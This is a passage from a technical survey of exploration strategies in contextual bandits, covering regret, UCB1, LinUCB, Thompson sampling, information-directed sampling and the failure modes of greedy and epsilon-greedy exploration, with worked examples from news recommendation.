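# Exploration and exploitation in contextual bandits with neural reward models

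## The contextual bandit problem

A contextual bandit is a decision problem that repeats over many rounds. In each round a program, called the learner, receives some information about the situation, picks one of several options and receives a reward for that option. It does not find out what reward the other options would have given. Recommending a film, placing an advertisement and choosing a treatment for a patient can all take this form. The learner has to use the same choices both to earn reward and to gather information. Picking the option that looks best (exploitation) adds little knowledge about the others, while trying one that looks worse (exploration) usually lowers the immediate reward.

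To choose well, the learner needs a reward model, a function that predicts the reward of an option in a given situation. Much of the early theory assumed a linear function. Researchers now often use a neural network, which can fit far more complicated patterns but has no exact formula for how far off its predictions may be.

### One round

News recommendation is a convenient example. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, set out the problem for a news module on Yahoo's front page. A visitor arrives, the site has a pool of articles, and the learner must pick one to show. Round $t$ then runs as follows:

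1. The learner observes the context $x_t$: what the site knows about the visitor, together with a description of each article in the pool.
2. It chooses an action $a_t$ (also called an arm), here one article.
3. It observes the reward $r_t$, which is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise, and updates the reward model with the new record $(x_t, a_t, r_t)$.

The expected reward of an article is its click-through rate, which differs from visitor to visitor. In Li and colleagues' example, a teenage boy is much more likely to click on an article about iPods than one about retirement plans. A model that uses features of visitors and articles can apply what it has learned to similar visitors and new articles. This is useful on a news site, where editors keep changing the pool of articles and many visitors have no history. On a log of more than 33 million events, Li and colleagues' contextual algorithm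 obtained 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored the context, and the advantage grew when data were scarcer.

If the context and the pool never change, the problem reduces to the older multi-armed bandit, in which one action is best in every round. Reinforcement learning is harder because an action also influences which situation comes next. In a contextual bandit, the learner takes the sequence of contexts as given, so the analysis ignores any effect that today's article has on who visits tomorrow.

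### Regret

The usual measure of performance is regret, the expected reward lost by not having taken the best action in every round. Write $f^*(x,a)$ for the true expected reward of action $a$ in context $x$. After $T$ rounds,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl[\max_{a} f^{*}(x_t,a)-f^{*}(x_t,a_t)\Bigr].$$

If the learner picks actions at random from some distribution, the second term is an average over that distribution. Suppose a visitor would click on the best article with probability 5% and on the one shown with probability 4%. The round then adds 0.01 to the regret, whether or not the visitor clicks. Regret compares the learner with the best article for each visitor, which is a stricter standard than the best single article for everyone. Nobody can calculate regret on a live website, because $f^*$ is unknown. Regret is used in theorems and simulations, and a company running the site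 has to count clicks instead.

The most important property of regret is how fast it grows. A learner that shows the 4% article in every round loses 10,000 expected clicks over a million rounds and 20,000 over two million. Its regret is linear because the loss per round never shrinks. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average loss per round goes to zero. If it grows like $\sqrt{T}$, for instance, a regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds becomes 1,000 after a million, and the average loss falls from 0.01 to 0.001 per round.

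The bandit problem dates to at least 1933, when William R. Thompson proposed dividing patients between two treatments according to the current probability that each was the better one. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, considered a player who repeatedly chooses one of two coins of unknown bias to toss and wins a dollar for every head. He showed that the player can match the better coin's average in the long run by tossing the coin with the higher average so far, except at sparse, prearranged times when each coin is tossed regardless of its record. The name comes from an imagined slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", with several arms. The contextual version became an active field with personalised news and advertising, as Lai and Siegmund (2018) recount in their memoir *Herbert Robbins*.

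In *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, Lai and Robbins (1985) established how slowly regret can grow in bandits without context. They considered rules whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of the number of rounds, whatever the arms' true rewards are. This condition excludes rules such as "always pull arm 1", which has no regret if arm 1 happens to be best but does badly otherwise. They proved that the regret of any rule that meets this condition must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. Each inferior arm must be tried a number of times that rises with this logarithm, and more times the harder its rewards are to tell from those of the best arm. Exploration therefore never stops, though it can become rare, since the logarithm only doubles between a thousand rounds and a million. Lai and Robbins also constructed rules that attain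 this limit.

The logarithmic rate applies when the arms' reward distributions stay fixed as the number of rounds $T$ grows. But for any given $T$, some arms can be so close in value that the learner can hardly tell them apart in time, and no rule can guarantee regret of a lower order than $\sqrt{T}$ in the worst such case.

### Feedback on the chosen action only

An image classifier learns from photographs that people have labelled. If it mistakes a cat for a dog, the label gives the right answer, and its predictions don't affect which photographs are in the collection. A bandit learner observes only the outcome of the action it chose. When a visitor clicks on the football story, the learner doesn't directly find out whether that visitor would have clicked on the pensions story, and next week's training data will include the pensions story only if the learner has shown it to someone.

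This makes underestimates last much longer than overestimates when the learner always shows the article with the highest predicted reward. If the model overrates an article, the learner shows it, collects few clicks, and lowers its estimate. If the model underrates an article, the learner does not show it and so collects no data that would raise the estimate.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives an example with two actions and no context. Action 1 always pays 1/2. Action 2 pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing, so it is better on average. The learner tries each action once, then always takes the one with the higher average so far. With probability 1/4, the single trial of action 2 pays nothing. Its average is then 0, below action 1's 1/2, so the learner never tries it again and the regret grows by 1/4 in every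 later round. If the learner saw both rewards each round, the average for action 2 would climb towards 3/4 and the learner would soon switch to it. Foster and Rakhlin conclude that the failure comes from the missing feedback, not from data arriving one round at a time.

With contexts, an article is less likely to stay neglected, because the same model makes predictions for many articles and visitors. Clicks on a story about savings accounts may raise the prediction for a pensions story that nobody has seen, or wrongly lower it. A new kind of visitor may also make the neglected story the top choice, so the learner gathers data on it without deliberately exploring. How far a learner can rely on such accidents is one of the main points in dispute.

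### Realizability

A learner could run a separate bandit for every distinct context. Foster and Rakhlin's bound for this approach grows with the square root of the number of contexts, which makes it useless for a site with detailed profiles. Thirty yes-or-no attributes allow about a billion profiles, and most will never occur twice. The learner therefore has to generalise, which it does by fixing in advance a class of candidate functions, such as all linear functions of the features or all functions that a given network design can compute.

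Realizability is the assumption that the true expected reward $f^*$ belongs to this class. With this assumption, researchers can prove regret bounds that depend on the size of the class and not on the number of contexts.

Suppose instead that an article appeals to the young and the old but not to the middle-aged, and the learner models its appeal as a linear function of age. No amount of data will make the model fit. If another article has the same moderate appeal at every age, the learner will keep showing the wrong article to some visitors, and regret will grow linearly. For such cases researchers often use a more lenient benchmark. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018), for example, defines regret relative to the best policy in a given set, where a policy is a fixed rule that assigns an action to each context.

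Realizability is more plausible for a large neural network because it can represent so many functions. But the assumption is only that some weights would produce the true reward function, not that training will find them from data shaped by the learner's own choices.

### Epistemic uncertainty and reward noise

Suppose the learner in Robbins's game earns a dollar for each head. It has tossed one coin 1,000 times and seen 500 heads, and it has never tossed the other. If every bias was equally likely at the outset for both coins, the predicted chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for each. If each coin then comes up heads on its next toss, the prediction rises to about 50.05% for the familiar coin and 67% for the new one.

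Epistemic uncertainty, such as doubt about a coin's bias, comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data accumulate. Reward noise, also called aleatoric uncertainty, is the randomness that remains in each toss even when the bias is known, and more tosses do not reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish the two as the reducible and irreducible parts of total uncertainty. Researchers do not use the terms consistently, which *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) criticizes.

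Only epistemic uncertainty gives a reason to explore. With many tosses left, the new coin is worth trying because the learner can drop it after a small loss if it turns out poor, or keep it for the rest of the game if it turns out good. A learner that mistook noise for epistemic uncertainty would go on favouring articles with erratic clicks long after it had estimated their click-through rates accurately.

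Noise still matters indirectly, because it determines how much data the learner needs. The typical error of an average falls with the square root of the number of observations, so halving the error takes four times as many observations. For an article with a 5% click-through rate, the typical error after 1,000 showings is about 0.7 percentage points, which is too large to reliably distinguish the article from one with a 4% rate.

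### What a neural reward model changes

A linear reward model is a weighted sum of features supplied by its designer. If teenagers like gadget stories more than their age and the topic would separately suggest, the model can use this only if the designer has included a feature for that combination. A neural network can learn such combinations in its hidden layers during training. *Learning to Attack* (2026), a paper on manipulating the contexts that bandit algorithms receive, identifies less reliance on domain knowledge as the benefit of neural models and accurate uncertainty estimation as one of their major challenges.

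That challenge can be solved explicitly for linear models. Li and colleagues fit the weights by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, and give an explicit formula for the width of a confidence interval around each prediction. In Bayesian terms, the same calculation yields a posterior, the probability distribution over reward models given the data seen so far. If the linear assumption holds, the learner can calculate how much epistemic uncertainty remains about any article for any visitor, including articles it has never shown.

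The formula requires fixed features. These may come from a network, and Foster and Rakhlin mention the last hidden layer of a pretrained network as a practical source. If the network keeps training, however, the features change with each update, and the formula does not account for errors in the features.

No comparable formula exists for the whole network. The weights affect the output through several non-linear layers, and many different settings of them can fit the same clicks about equally well but give different predictions for articles the learner has not shown. Computing an exact posterior would require weighing all of these settings, which is infeasible for networks of practical size. Ordinary training returns only one setting, so it gives a single number for each article, just as it would give 0.5 for both of the two coins.

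The lack of a closed-form estimator also weakens the theory. Oh, Park and Paik (2025), in *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, study a variant in which the learner compares two actions and sees only which one wins. They report that, without such an estimator, earlier proofs required the network's width to grow with the fourteenth power of the number of rounds. Their own analysis reduces this to roughly the sixth power. Even with this large improvement, 100 rounds would require layers a trillion units wide, ignoring constants, and nobody builds networks that wide. *Bootstrap-Conditioned Action Selection with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also describes reliable exploration guarantees as hard to obtain for heavily parameterised networks, particularly when data are scarce, which is when a learner most needs to explore.

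Researchers disagree about how much a learner loses without an uncertainty estimate, and they have taken three approaches. The first approximates the uncertainty and explores where it is large, either by adding a bonus to uncertain predictions (upper confidence bounds) or by acting on a model drawn at random from an approximate posterior (Thompson sampling). The second chooses greedily and relies on the variety of contexts for exploration. This method came a close second in Bietti and colleagues' tests of linear models on more than 500 datasets. The third, inverse gap weighting, uses no uncertainty estimate and chooses actions at random, giving each a smaller probability the further its predicted reward falls below the best.

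## Exploring by uncertainty in linear models

Exploring where a model is uncertain is best justified when the learner can calculate that uncertainty exactly, as it can for separate arms without context and for linear reward models with fixed features. In both settings, researchers have proved that exploring this way keeps regret close to the smallest possible.

### Confidence bounds for separate arms

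Lai and Robbins's rules reached the logarithmic limit but were generally hard to compute, since an arm's score depended on its entire sequence of rewards. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, showed that a one-line formula is enough. Their rule, UCB1, applies to rewards between 0 and 1. The learner tries every arm once, and from then on takes the arm with the highest value of

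$$\bar r_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}.$$

The first term is the average reward of arm $a$ so far, and $n_a$ is the number of times the learner has taken it. The second term is a bonus for epistemic uncertainty. Suppose that after 1,000 rounds one arm has an average of 0.6 over 900 trials and another has an average of 0.5 over 100. The bonuses are about 0.12 and 0.37, so the learner takes the second arm. If that arm is worse, further trials shrink its bonus and the learner returns to the first. While an arm goes untried, its count stays fixed and its bonus grows with $\ln t$, so the learner always tries it again eventually.

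Auer and colleagues made the bonus large enough that an arm's average reward rarely differs from its true expected reward by more than the bonus. For any given number of trials, the chance of a larger error is at most $t^{-4}$ in each direction. Without such errors, the best arm scores at least its true expected reward, and an inferior arm scores at most its own expected reward plus twice its bonus. The learner can therefore choose an arm whose expected reward is $\Delta$ below the best only while twice that arm's bonus is at least $\Delta$. It tries such an arm at most about $8\ln T/\Delta^2$ times in $T$ rounds, plus a small constant to account for the rare larger errors, so regret grows logarithmically.

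The guarantee holds after any number of rounds, but it can be very loose. For two articles with click-through rates of 5% and 4%, it limits the showings of the worse article in a million rounds to about 1.1 million, which is more than the total number of rounds. The bound is loose partly because the bonus allows for the most variable rewards possible between 0 and 1, and rare clicks vary much less. Auer and colleagues also tried a bonus based on each arm's observed variance. It did substantially better in nearly all their simulations, but they could not prove a regret bound for it.

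Their simulations also included a rule that usually takes the arm with the best average but sometimes picks one at random, with a probability that falls over time. When they tuned this probability to the problem, the rule almost always did best. But no single setting worked reasonably well across all seven test problems, and performance fell quickly when the setting was wrong. The variance-based version of UCB1 mostly came close to the tuned rule without any tuning. This advantage is more modest than the theorems might suggest, but it matters when a learner faces a new problem and cannot tune the rule in advance.

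### Sharing data through features

UCB1 learns about each arm separately, so every new article starts from nothing and every visitor counts as the same. LinUCB, the algorithm that Li and colleagues tested on Yahoo's front page, carries the idea over to a linear reward model. Write $x_{t,a}$ for a vector of $d$ features that describes the visitor and article $a$ together, and suppose that the expected reward is $x_{t,a}^\top\theta^*$ for some unknown weights $\theta^*$. Let $x_s$ be the vector for the article that the learner showed in an earlier round $s$. Ridge regression then gives

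$$A_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s<t}x_s x_s^\top,\qquad \hat\theta_t=A_t^{-1}\sum_{s<t}r_s x_s,$$

where $\lambda>0$ sets the penalty on large weights. Li and colleagues' basic version keeps separate weights and a separate matrix for each article; the formulas are the same when all articles share one set, which is easier to follow.

The matrix $A_t$ records how much data the learner has in each direction of feature space. The uncertainty about a vector $x$ is its width,

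$$w_t(x)=\sqrt{x^\top A_t^{-1}x},$$

and LinUCB takes the action with the highest value of

$$x_{t,a}^\top\hat\theta_t+\alpha\,w_t(x_{t,a}),$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the bonus. If every action has a feature entirely to itself, the width of an action with $n$ observations is $1/\sqrt{\lambda+n}$, which is essentially the square-root law of UCB1.

A small example shows the rule at work. Take two features and $\lambda=1$, and suppose the learner has 99 observations along the first feature and 3 along the second. Then

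$$A=\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

An action with only the first feature has width $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$, and one with only the second has width $1/\sqrt{4}=0.5$. If their predicted rewards are 0.6 and 0.4 and the bonus weight is 1, their scores are 0.7 and 0.9, so LinUCB takes the second action.

Two rewards of zero in a row would lower the second action's score to about 0.67, and the learner would switch to the first. If every reward equaled the predicted 0.4, the learner would take the second action eight times before that action's score fell below 0.7. An article with features $(0.6, 0.8)$ that the learner has never shown has a width of about 0.40, because its features lie mostly in the direction with little data.

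Li and colleagues point out that $w_t(x)$ is the posterior standard deviation of the expected reward at $x$, if the prior is Gaussian and the reward noise is Gaussian with variance one. They also point out that one more observation at $x$ would reduce the entropy of the posterior over the weights, a measure of its spread, by $\tfrac12\ln(1+w_t(x)^2)$. In the example, the second action would reduce it by 0.11 and the first by only 0.005. The bonus therefore favours actions from which the learner would learn more about the linear model.

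The amount of computation grows linearly with the number of actions and at most cubically with the number of features, and articles can enter or leave the pool at any time.

### Linear Thompson sampling

The Bayesian reading leads directly to another algorithm. In every round the learner draws one vector of weights from the posterior and takes the action that is best under it:

$$\tilde\theta_t\sim\mathcal N\bigl(\hat\theta_t,\;v^2A_t^{-1}\bigr),\qquad a_t=\arg\max_a x_{t,a}^\top\tilde\theta_t.$$

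Agrawal and Goyal (2012) analysed this form in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*. Here $v$ scales the spread of the draws, much as $\alpha$ scales the bonus in LinUCB. With $v=1$ in the example, the sampled reward of the first action has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.1, and that of the second has mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.5. The learner takes the second action when its sampled reward is higher, which happens in about 35% of draws, whereas LinUCB would always take it. The learner selects each action with the posterior probability that it is the best, without having to calculate that probability.

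Randomising helps when feedback arrives late. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, Chapelle and Li simulated a changing pool of ten items without context over a million rounds. With immediate feedback, a UCB rule had a regret of about 24,000 and Thompson sampling about 9,000. When feedback came only every 1,000 rounds, the figures rose to about 226,000 and 59,000. Without new data, a UCB rule keeps making the same choice, so it repeats any mistake until the next batch arrives, whereas Thompson sampling spreads its choices over several plausible items. Chapelle and Li also found Thompson sampling competitive with LinUCB on advertising and news data, but in those tests they used logistic regression with an approximate posterior that ignored correlations between weights.

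### Why regret grows like $d\sqrt T$

LinUCB's guarantee requires a bonus large enough to cover the prediction error. Li and colleagues gave a formula for $\alpha$ that assumes the rewards are independent given the features. This assumption fails in a bandit because earlier rewards influence which actions the learner takes, and therefore which data it has. *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, lists Li and colleagues' paper among several that made this mistake.

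Their own proof needs only a weaker property: given everything that came before, the noise in the next reward averages zero. They showed that with probability at least $1-\delta$, in all rounds at once and for every vector $x$,

$$|x^\top\hat\theta_t-x^\top\theta^*|\le\sqrt{\beta_t}\,w_t(x),\qquad \sqrt{\beta_t}=R\sqrt{\ln\frac{\det A_t}{\lambda^d\delta^2}}+\sqrt\lambda\,S.$$

Here $R$ bounds the size of the noise and $S$ bounds the length of $\theta^*$. If rewards in the two-feature example lie between 0 and 1, then $R=1/2$. With $S=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the valid bonus weight is then about 2.7, well above the weight of 1 used in that example.

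Suppose now that the learner uses $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ as its bonus weight and that the inequality holds. Let $x_*$ be the vector of the best action in round $t$ and $x_t$ that of the action taken. Then

$$x_*^\top\theta^*\;\le\;x_*^\top\hat\theta_t+\sqrt{\beta_t}\,w_t(x_*)\;\le\;x_t^\top\hat\theta_t+\sqrt{\beta_t}\,w_t(x_t)\;\le\;x_t^\top\theta^*+2\sqrt{\beta_t}\,w_t(x_t).$$

The outer steps use the confidence inequality, and the middle one holds because the learner took the action with the highest score. The regret of the round is therefore at most twice the bonus of the chosen action. If the regret is large, the learner must have been very uncertain about that action, so observing its reward provides a lot of information.

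The learner cannot stay uncertain for long. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011), an earlier version of the same work, shows this using the determinant of $A_t$. Each choice multiplies the determinant by $1+w_t(x_t)^2$. In the example, the determinant is 400; taking the second action raises it to 500, and taking the first raises it only to 404. But if no feature vector is longer than 1, the determinant after $T$ rounds cannot exceed $(\lambda+T/d)^d$, so its logarithm grows at most like $d\ln T$. With ten features, $\lambda=1$ and a million rounds, the logarithm can rise by at most 115. A choice with a width of 0.5 or more raises it by at least 0.22, so the learner can make at most 515 such choices in those million rounds.

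The same budget limits the sum of the squared widths to the order of $d\ln T$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the widths themselves is then at most of the order of $\sqrt{T\,d\ln T}$. The bonus weight contributes another factor of about $\sqrt{d\ln T}$, and multiplying the two gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=O\bigl(d\sqrt T\,\ln T\bigr).$$

The bound does not depend on the number of possible actions. A site with a million articles and 20 features has to learn only 20 weights.

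Up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better in general. *Optimal Regret for Single Index Bandits* (2026) cites a matching lower bound of order $d\sqrt T$, which Dani, Hayes and Kakade proved in 2008 for problems that may have infinitely many actions. Regret can be lower when the number of actions is limited. *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2011) proves a regret bound of order $\sqrt{dT}$, up to logarithmic factors, for an algorithm built on upper confidence bounds, along with a matching lower bound.

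The size of the confidence set matters in practice as well as in the proof. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues reported an order-of-magnitude improvement when they replaced an older, wider set with their own in a simulated two-dimensional problem. Both sets were valid, but the wider one led the learner to explore far more than necessary.

### The weaker guarantee for Thompson sampling

For linear Thompson sampling, Agrawal and Goyal proved a regret bound of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ up to logarithms. This is $\sqrt d$ times the bound for the UCB algorithm, or ten times when there are 100 features. A second bound, of order $d\sqrt{T\ln N}$, is tighter when the number of actions $N$ is small.

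The difference comes from how the algorithms achieve optimism. A UCB learner adds its bonus in every round, so the best action's score is never below its true value while the confidence set holds. Under Thompson sampling, the sampled value of the best action must exceed its true value often enough for the learner to keep trying it. The estimate for that action may be too low by about $\sqrt d$ widths. If the draws had a standard deviation of just one width, a draw high enough to make up for this would become exponentially rare as $d$ grows. Agrawal and Goyal therefore set $v$ to the order of $\sqrt d$, which keeps the chance of an optimistic draw above about 5% in every round. The wider draws also make bad actions look good more often, which adds the extra factor of $\sqrt d$ to the regret bound.

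Evidence suggests that the problem lies in the algorithm and not only in the proof. *On Frequentist Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (2020) constructs cases where the true noise or weights do not follow the algorithm's assumed distributions, and the version without widening has linear regret for a time that grows exponentially with $d$. But Mallick (2026), in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, proved a regret lower bound of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ for a version that widens the posterior by the usual amount, so a better analysis of that version could not remove the extra factor.

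All of these bounds are frequentist, meaning that they must hold for every fixed $\theta^*$. The bounds are better for Bayesian regret, which averages over problems drawn from the prior. If the prior and the noise model are correct, ordinary Thompson sampling has Bayesian regret of order $d\sqrt T$, the same rate as UCB. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) gives matching upper and lower bounds for the Gaussian case and shows that a vague prior adds a constant term to the regret, whereas earlier bounds multiplied that term by $\sqrt T$.

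Practitioners have tended to explore less than the frequentist theory prescribes. Chapelle and Li found that narrowing the posterior often reduced average regret over the horizons they simulated, but led to very large regret in some runs. Li and colleagues warn that the theoretical value of $\alpha$ may be too large in some applications and suggest tuning it. The theoretical settings protect against runs with very large regret, but a company that cares mainly about average clicks may reasonably accept more of that risk and give up the guarantee.

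Thompson sampling also has a computational advantage, which the regret bounds do not measure, when the actions form a continuous set. Finding the action with the highest upper confidence bound can then be NP-hard, while Thompson sampling only has to maximise a linear function, which is easy for many such sets. With a short list of articles, either algorithm can score each one.

### A correct model and a valid width

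The regret argument requires realizability, meaning that the expected reward is linear in the features. It does not require Gaussian rewards, even for Thompson sampling. Agrawal and Goyal use Gaussian distributions to define the algorithm, but their bound holds for any noise with sufficiently thin tails.

The width cannot be used to detect a failure of that assumption, because the formula for $w_t(x)$ contains the feature vectors of past actions but none of the rewards. In the earlier example of an article whose appeal is not linear in age, the width still shrinks each time the article is shown, so the learner becomes more confident in predictions that stay wrong. Agrawal and Goyal knew of no algorithm with a non-trivial regret bound for linear models when realizability fails.

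Even with a correct model, the learner needs values for $R$ and $S$ before seeing any data. *Gray-Box Optimization using Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the standard regret analysis for linear bandits assumes a known bound on the length of $\theta^*$. If the designer guesses too low, the confidence set may miss the true weights and the proof no longer applies. A guess that is too high keeps the guarantee but leads to more exploration than necessary. For click rates, the limits on the reward determine a value for $R$, but the weights have no equally obvious limit.

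### Informative actions that are never best

Even when the posterior is exactly right, upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling only take actions that might be the best. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, show with examples how much this restriction can hurt performance.

In one of them, the learner chooses among actions numbered 0 to $K$. Action $\theta$, which is one of actions 1 to $K$, gives a reward of 1, and the others in that range give 0. Action 0 always gives $1/(2\theta)$. This is at most 1/2, so action 0 is never the best, and neither algorithm ever takes it. Both instead try the other actions one at a time, making 49.5 wrong guesses on average when $K=100$. A single trial of action 0 would reveal $\theta$ and add less than 1 to the regret.

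Russo and Van Roy call that example somewhat contrived but give others closer to real use. Suppose a shop can display ten products at a time to a customer who belongs to one of 100 types, and each product suits one type. If the shop knew the customer's type, it would fill all ten places with products for that type. Only single-type displays can therefore be the best, so a UCB or Thompson learner tests one type per round and takes on the order of 100 rounds to find the right type. A display with products for ten different types is never the best, but it tests all ten at once. If customers reliably choose a product that suits them, the shop can use such displays to find the right type within about ten rounds.

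The restriction also affects linear models. If the learner knows that exactly one of 1,024 weights equals 1 and the rest are zero, finding that weight by trying features one at a time can take 1,024 rounds. Averaging half of the remaining features in each round has the same expected reward as trying one of them, but it rules out half the candidates, so ten rounds are enough.

Their alternative, information-directed sampling, prices information explicitly. Let $\Delta_t(\pi)$ be the expected regret in the current round if the learner draws its action from the distribution $\pi$. Let $g_t(\pi)$ be the expected information gain, defined as the expected reduction in the entropy of the posterior over which action is best. The learner chooses the distribution that minimises

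$$\Psi_t(\pi)=\frac{\Delta_t(\pi)^2}{g_t(\pi)},$$

the squared regret per bit of information. In the first example with $K=100$, action 0 has an expected regret of 0.97 and yields 6.6 bits, for a ratio of about 0.14. Guessing one of the other actions has an expected regret of 0.99 but yields only 0.08 bits, for a ratio of about 12.

The gain in information-directed sampling counts only information about which action is best, whereas LinUCB's bonus rewards any reduction in uncertainty about the weights, including weights that could not change the decision. In Russo and Van Roy's simulations of standard bandit problems, including linear ones, information-directed sampling had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling, which already perform well on these problems.

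The main drawback is computation. Russo and Van Roy give practical methods for several standard problems, including linear bandits, but acknowledge that the calculation can be demanding when there are many actions or the information gain is hard to evaluate. Their formulation has a fixed set of actions and no changing contexts. The method also relies on the posterior more heavily than Thompson sampling, which needs only a single draw, because the learner must predict how each possible observation would change its beliefs.

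## How greedy, epsilon-greedy and softmax exploration fail

The methods for linear models all depend on a posterior or a confidence width, which a neural network does not provide. Three simpler rules need only the predicted rewards, so they work with any model. Greedy choice takes the action with the highest prediction. Epsilon-greedy does the same, except that in a small fraction ε of rounds it picks an action uniformly at random. Softmax, also called Boltzmann exploration, always picks at random but gives actions with higher predictions a higher probability. All three can keep losing reward indefinitely, even with only two actions.

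### Greedy choice

In Foster and Rakhlin's two-action example, one unlucky trial made a greedy learner abandon the better action permanently. The same can happen when the gap between the actions is smaller. If a safe arm is known to give a reward of 0.5, and a second arm gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, the second arm is better by 0.1 per round on average. Its first trial fails with probability 0.4, after which a greedy learner never tries it again. This alone adds 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 to the expected regret of every later round.

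The full loss is larger because the learner can still drop the second arm after a successful first trial. After one success and two failures, for example, the arm's average is 1/3, and the learner drops it. By a standard result on random walks, the chance that failures outnumber successes at some point is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. If the learner breaks ties in favour of the second arm, its long-run regret is therefore about 0.067 per round. Choosing either arm with equal probability in every round would give a regret of only 0.05. Trying the second arm ten times at the start would reduce the chance of dropping it to about 41%.

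*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) explains such failures using the concept of a decoy. A decoy is a wrong reward function that the learner considers possible. Its best arm is not truly the best, but it predicts that arm's reward correctly. In the example, the belief that the second arm's mean reward is 0.3 is a decoy, because it makes the safe arm look best and data from the safe arm cannot contradict it.

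For finite sets of candidate functions, Slivkins and colleagues proved that if a decoy exists, a greedy learner that starts with one trial of each arm has a positive probability of choosing the decoy's arm forever. Its expected regret is therefore linear, even if that probability is very small. If there is no decoy, its regret grows only logarithmically. For instance, a learner that knew the two arms' expected rewards add up to 1.1 could work out the second arm's value from the safe arm's. With contexts, greedy choice succeeds for linear models if the contexts are varied enough, but fails on almost all problems if the learner assumes only that rewards change smoothly. A flexible neural network can represent many functions, so decoys are hard to rule out.

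### Epsilon-greedy

With ε = 0.1, the learner takes the second arm in at least 5% of rounds, so it eventually identifies that arm as the better one. Even then, it keeps taking the safe arm in 5% of rounds, which adds an average of 0.005 per round to its regret. This is far less than the greedy learner loses, but regret still grows linearly, as it does for any constant ε.

To make regret sublinear, the designer has to choose a smaller ε for a longer run. Foster and Rakhlin derive the best general choice for $A$ arms and $T$ rounds. By round $t$, the random picks alone have given each arm about $\varepsilon t/A$ trials, so the typical error of its average is about $\sqrt{A/(\varepsilon t)}$. A greedy pick loses at most twice the largest such error. Adding this up over all rounds, and counting a loss of at most 1 for each random pick, gives

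$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{AT}{\varepsilon}}+\varepsilon T,$$

up to logarithmic factors. Raising ε shrinks the first term and increases the second. The two are equal at $\varepsilon=(A/T)^{1/3}$, where the bound is of order $A^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Upper confidence bounds guarantee $\sqrt{AT}$. For two arms and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the figures are about 12,600 and 1,400. Exploring at random for an initial period and then committing to the best-looking arm has the same $T^{2/3}$ guarantee as epsilon-greedy. A schedule tuned to the actual reward gaps can do much better, as in Auer and colleagues' simulations, but the learner does not know the gaps in advance.

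Epsilon-greedy is inefficient because it spreads its random picks evenly across all actions. Suppose a learner has 20 actions, of which one is known to be good, 18 are known to be poor and one is new. With ε = 0.1, it makes about 100 random picks in 1,000 rounds. About 90 of them go to the poor actions and only five to the new one. A UCB learner would direct most of its exploration to the new action, which has by far the largest bonus.

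Epsilon-greedy nevertheless remains common on recommendation platforms. *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* (Che and McInerney, 2025), a paper from Netflix and Columbia, reports that engineers choose it because it is simple and works with whatever prediction model they already have. New titles often matter for only a week or two, and the platform may update its model once a day. In simulations with linear reward models under such conditions, Che and McInerney found that random exploration with a well-chosen schedule could beat Thompson sampling updated in batches. The best schedule depended heavily on how many users arrived between updates. The $T^{2/3}$ rate describes long runs, and a platform with only a handful of updates may never run long enough for it to matter.

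### A customer-support bot

Random picks also determine how useful the logged data are later. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) recommends avoiding epsilon-greedy, based on the team's experience with the Microsoft Virtual Agent, a bot that answered customers' questions about Microsoft products. One component of the bot decided whether to offer a solution at once, ask a clarifying question or give up. Its main reward was the customer's reply when asked whether the solution had helped. The team used logged conversations to train new policies and to estimate how well each would do before deploying it.

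To evaluate a new policy from old logs, the team weighted each record by the ratio of the new policy's probability of taking the logged action to the old policy's. With 20 actions and ε = 0.1, the old policy takes each action it does not prefer with probability 0.1/20 = 0.005. If the new policy prefers one of these actions, every record of it counts 200 times. Karampatziakis and colleagues considered a new policy that agrees with the old one half the time and otherwise acts randomly. A few heavily weighted records then dominate the estimate, and 100,000 conversations are only about as informative as 1,000.

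They also objected that epsilon-greedy treats all the other actions as equally plausible and ignores uncertainty. Their first replacement fixed only the first problem, by ranking the candidate answers and giving higher-ranked ones larger probabilities, which the engineers set by hand. Even this crude method made the estimates much more reliable, because the random picks went to answers that a new policy might plausibly choose. For systems that already run on a learned model, they recommended softmax.

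### Softmax

Softmax takes arm $a$, whose average reward so far is $\bar r_a$, with probability

$$p_a=\frac{e^{\eta \bar r_a}}{\sum_b e^{\eta \bar r_b}},$$

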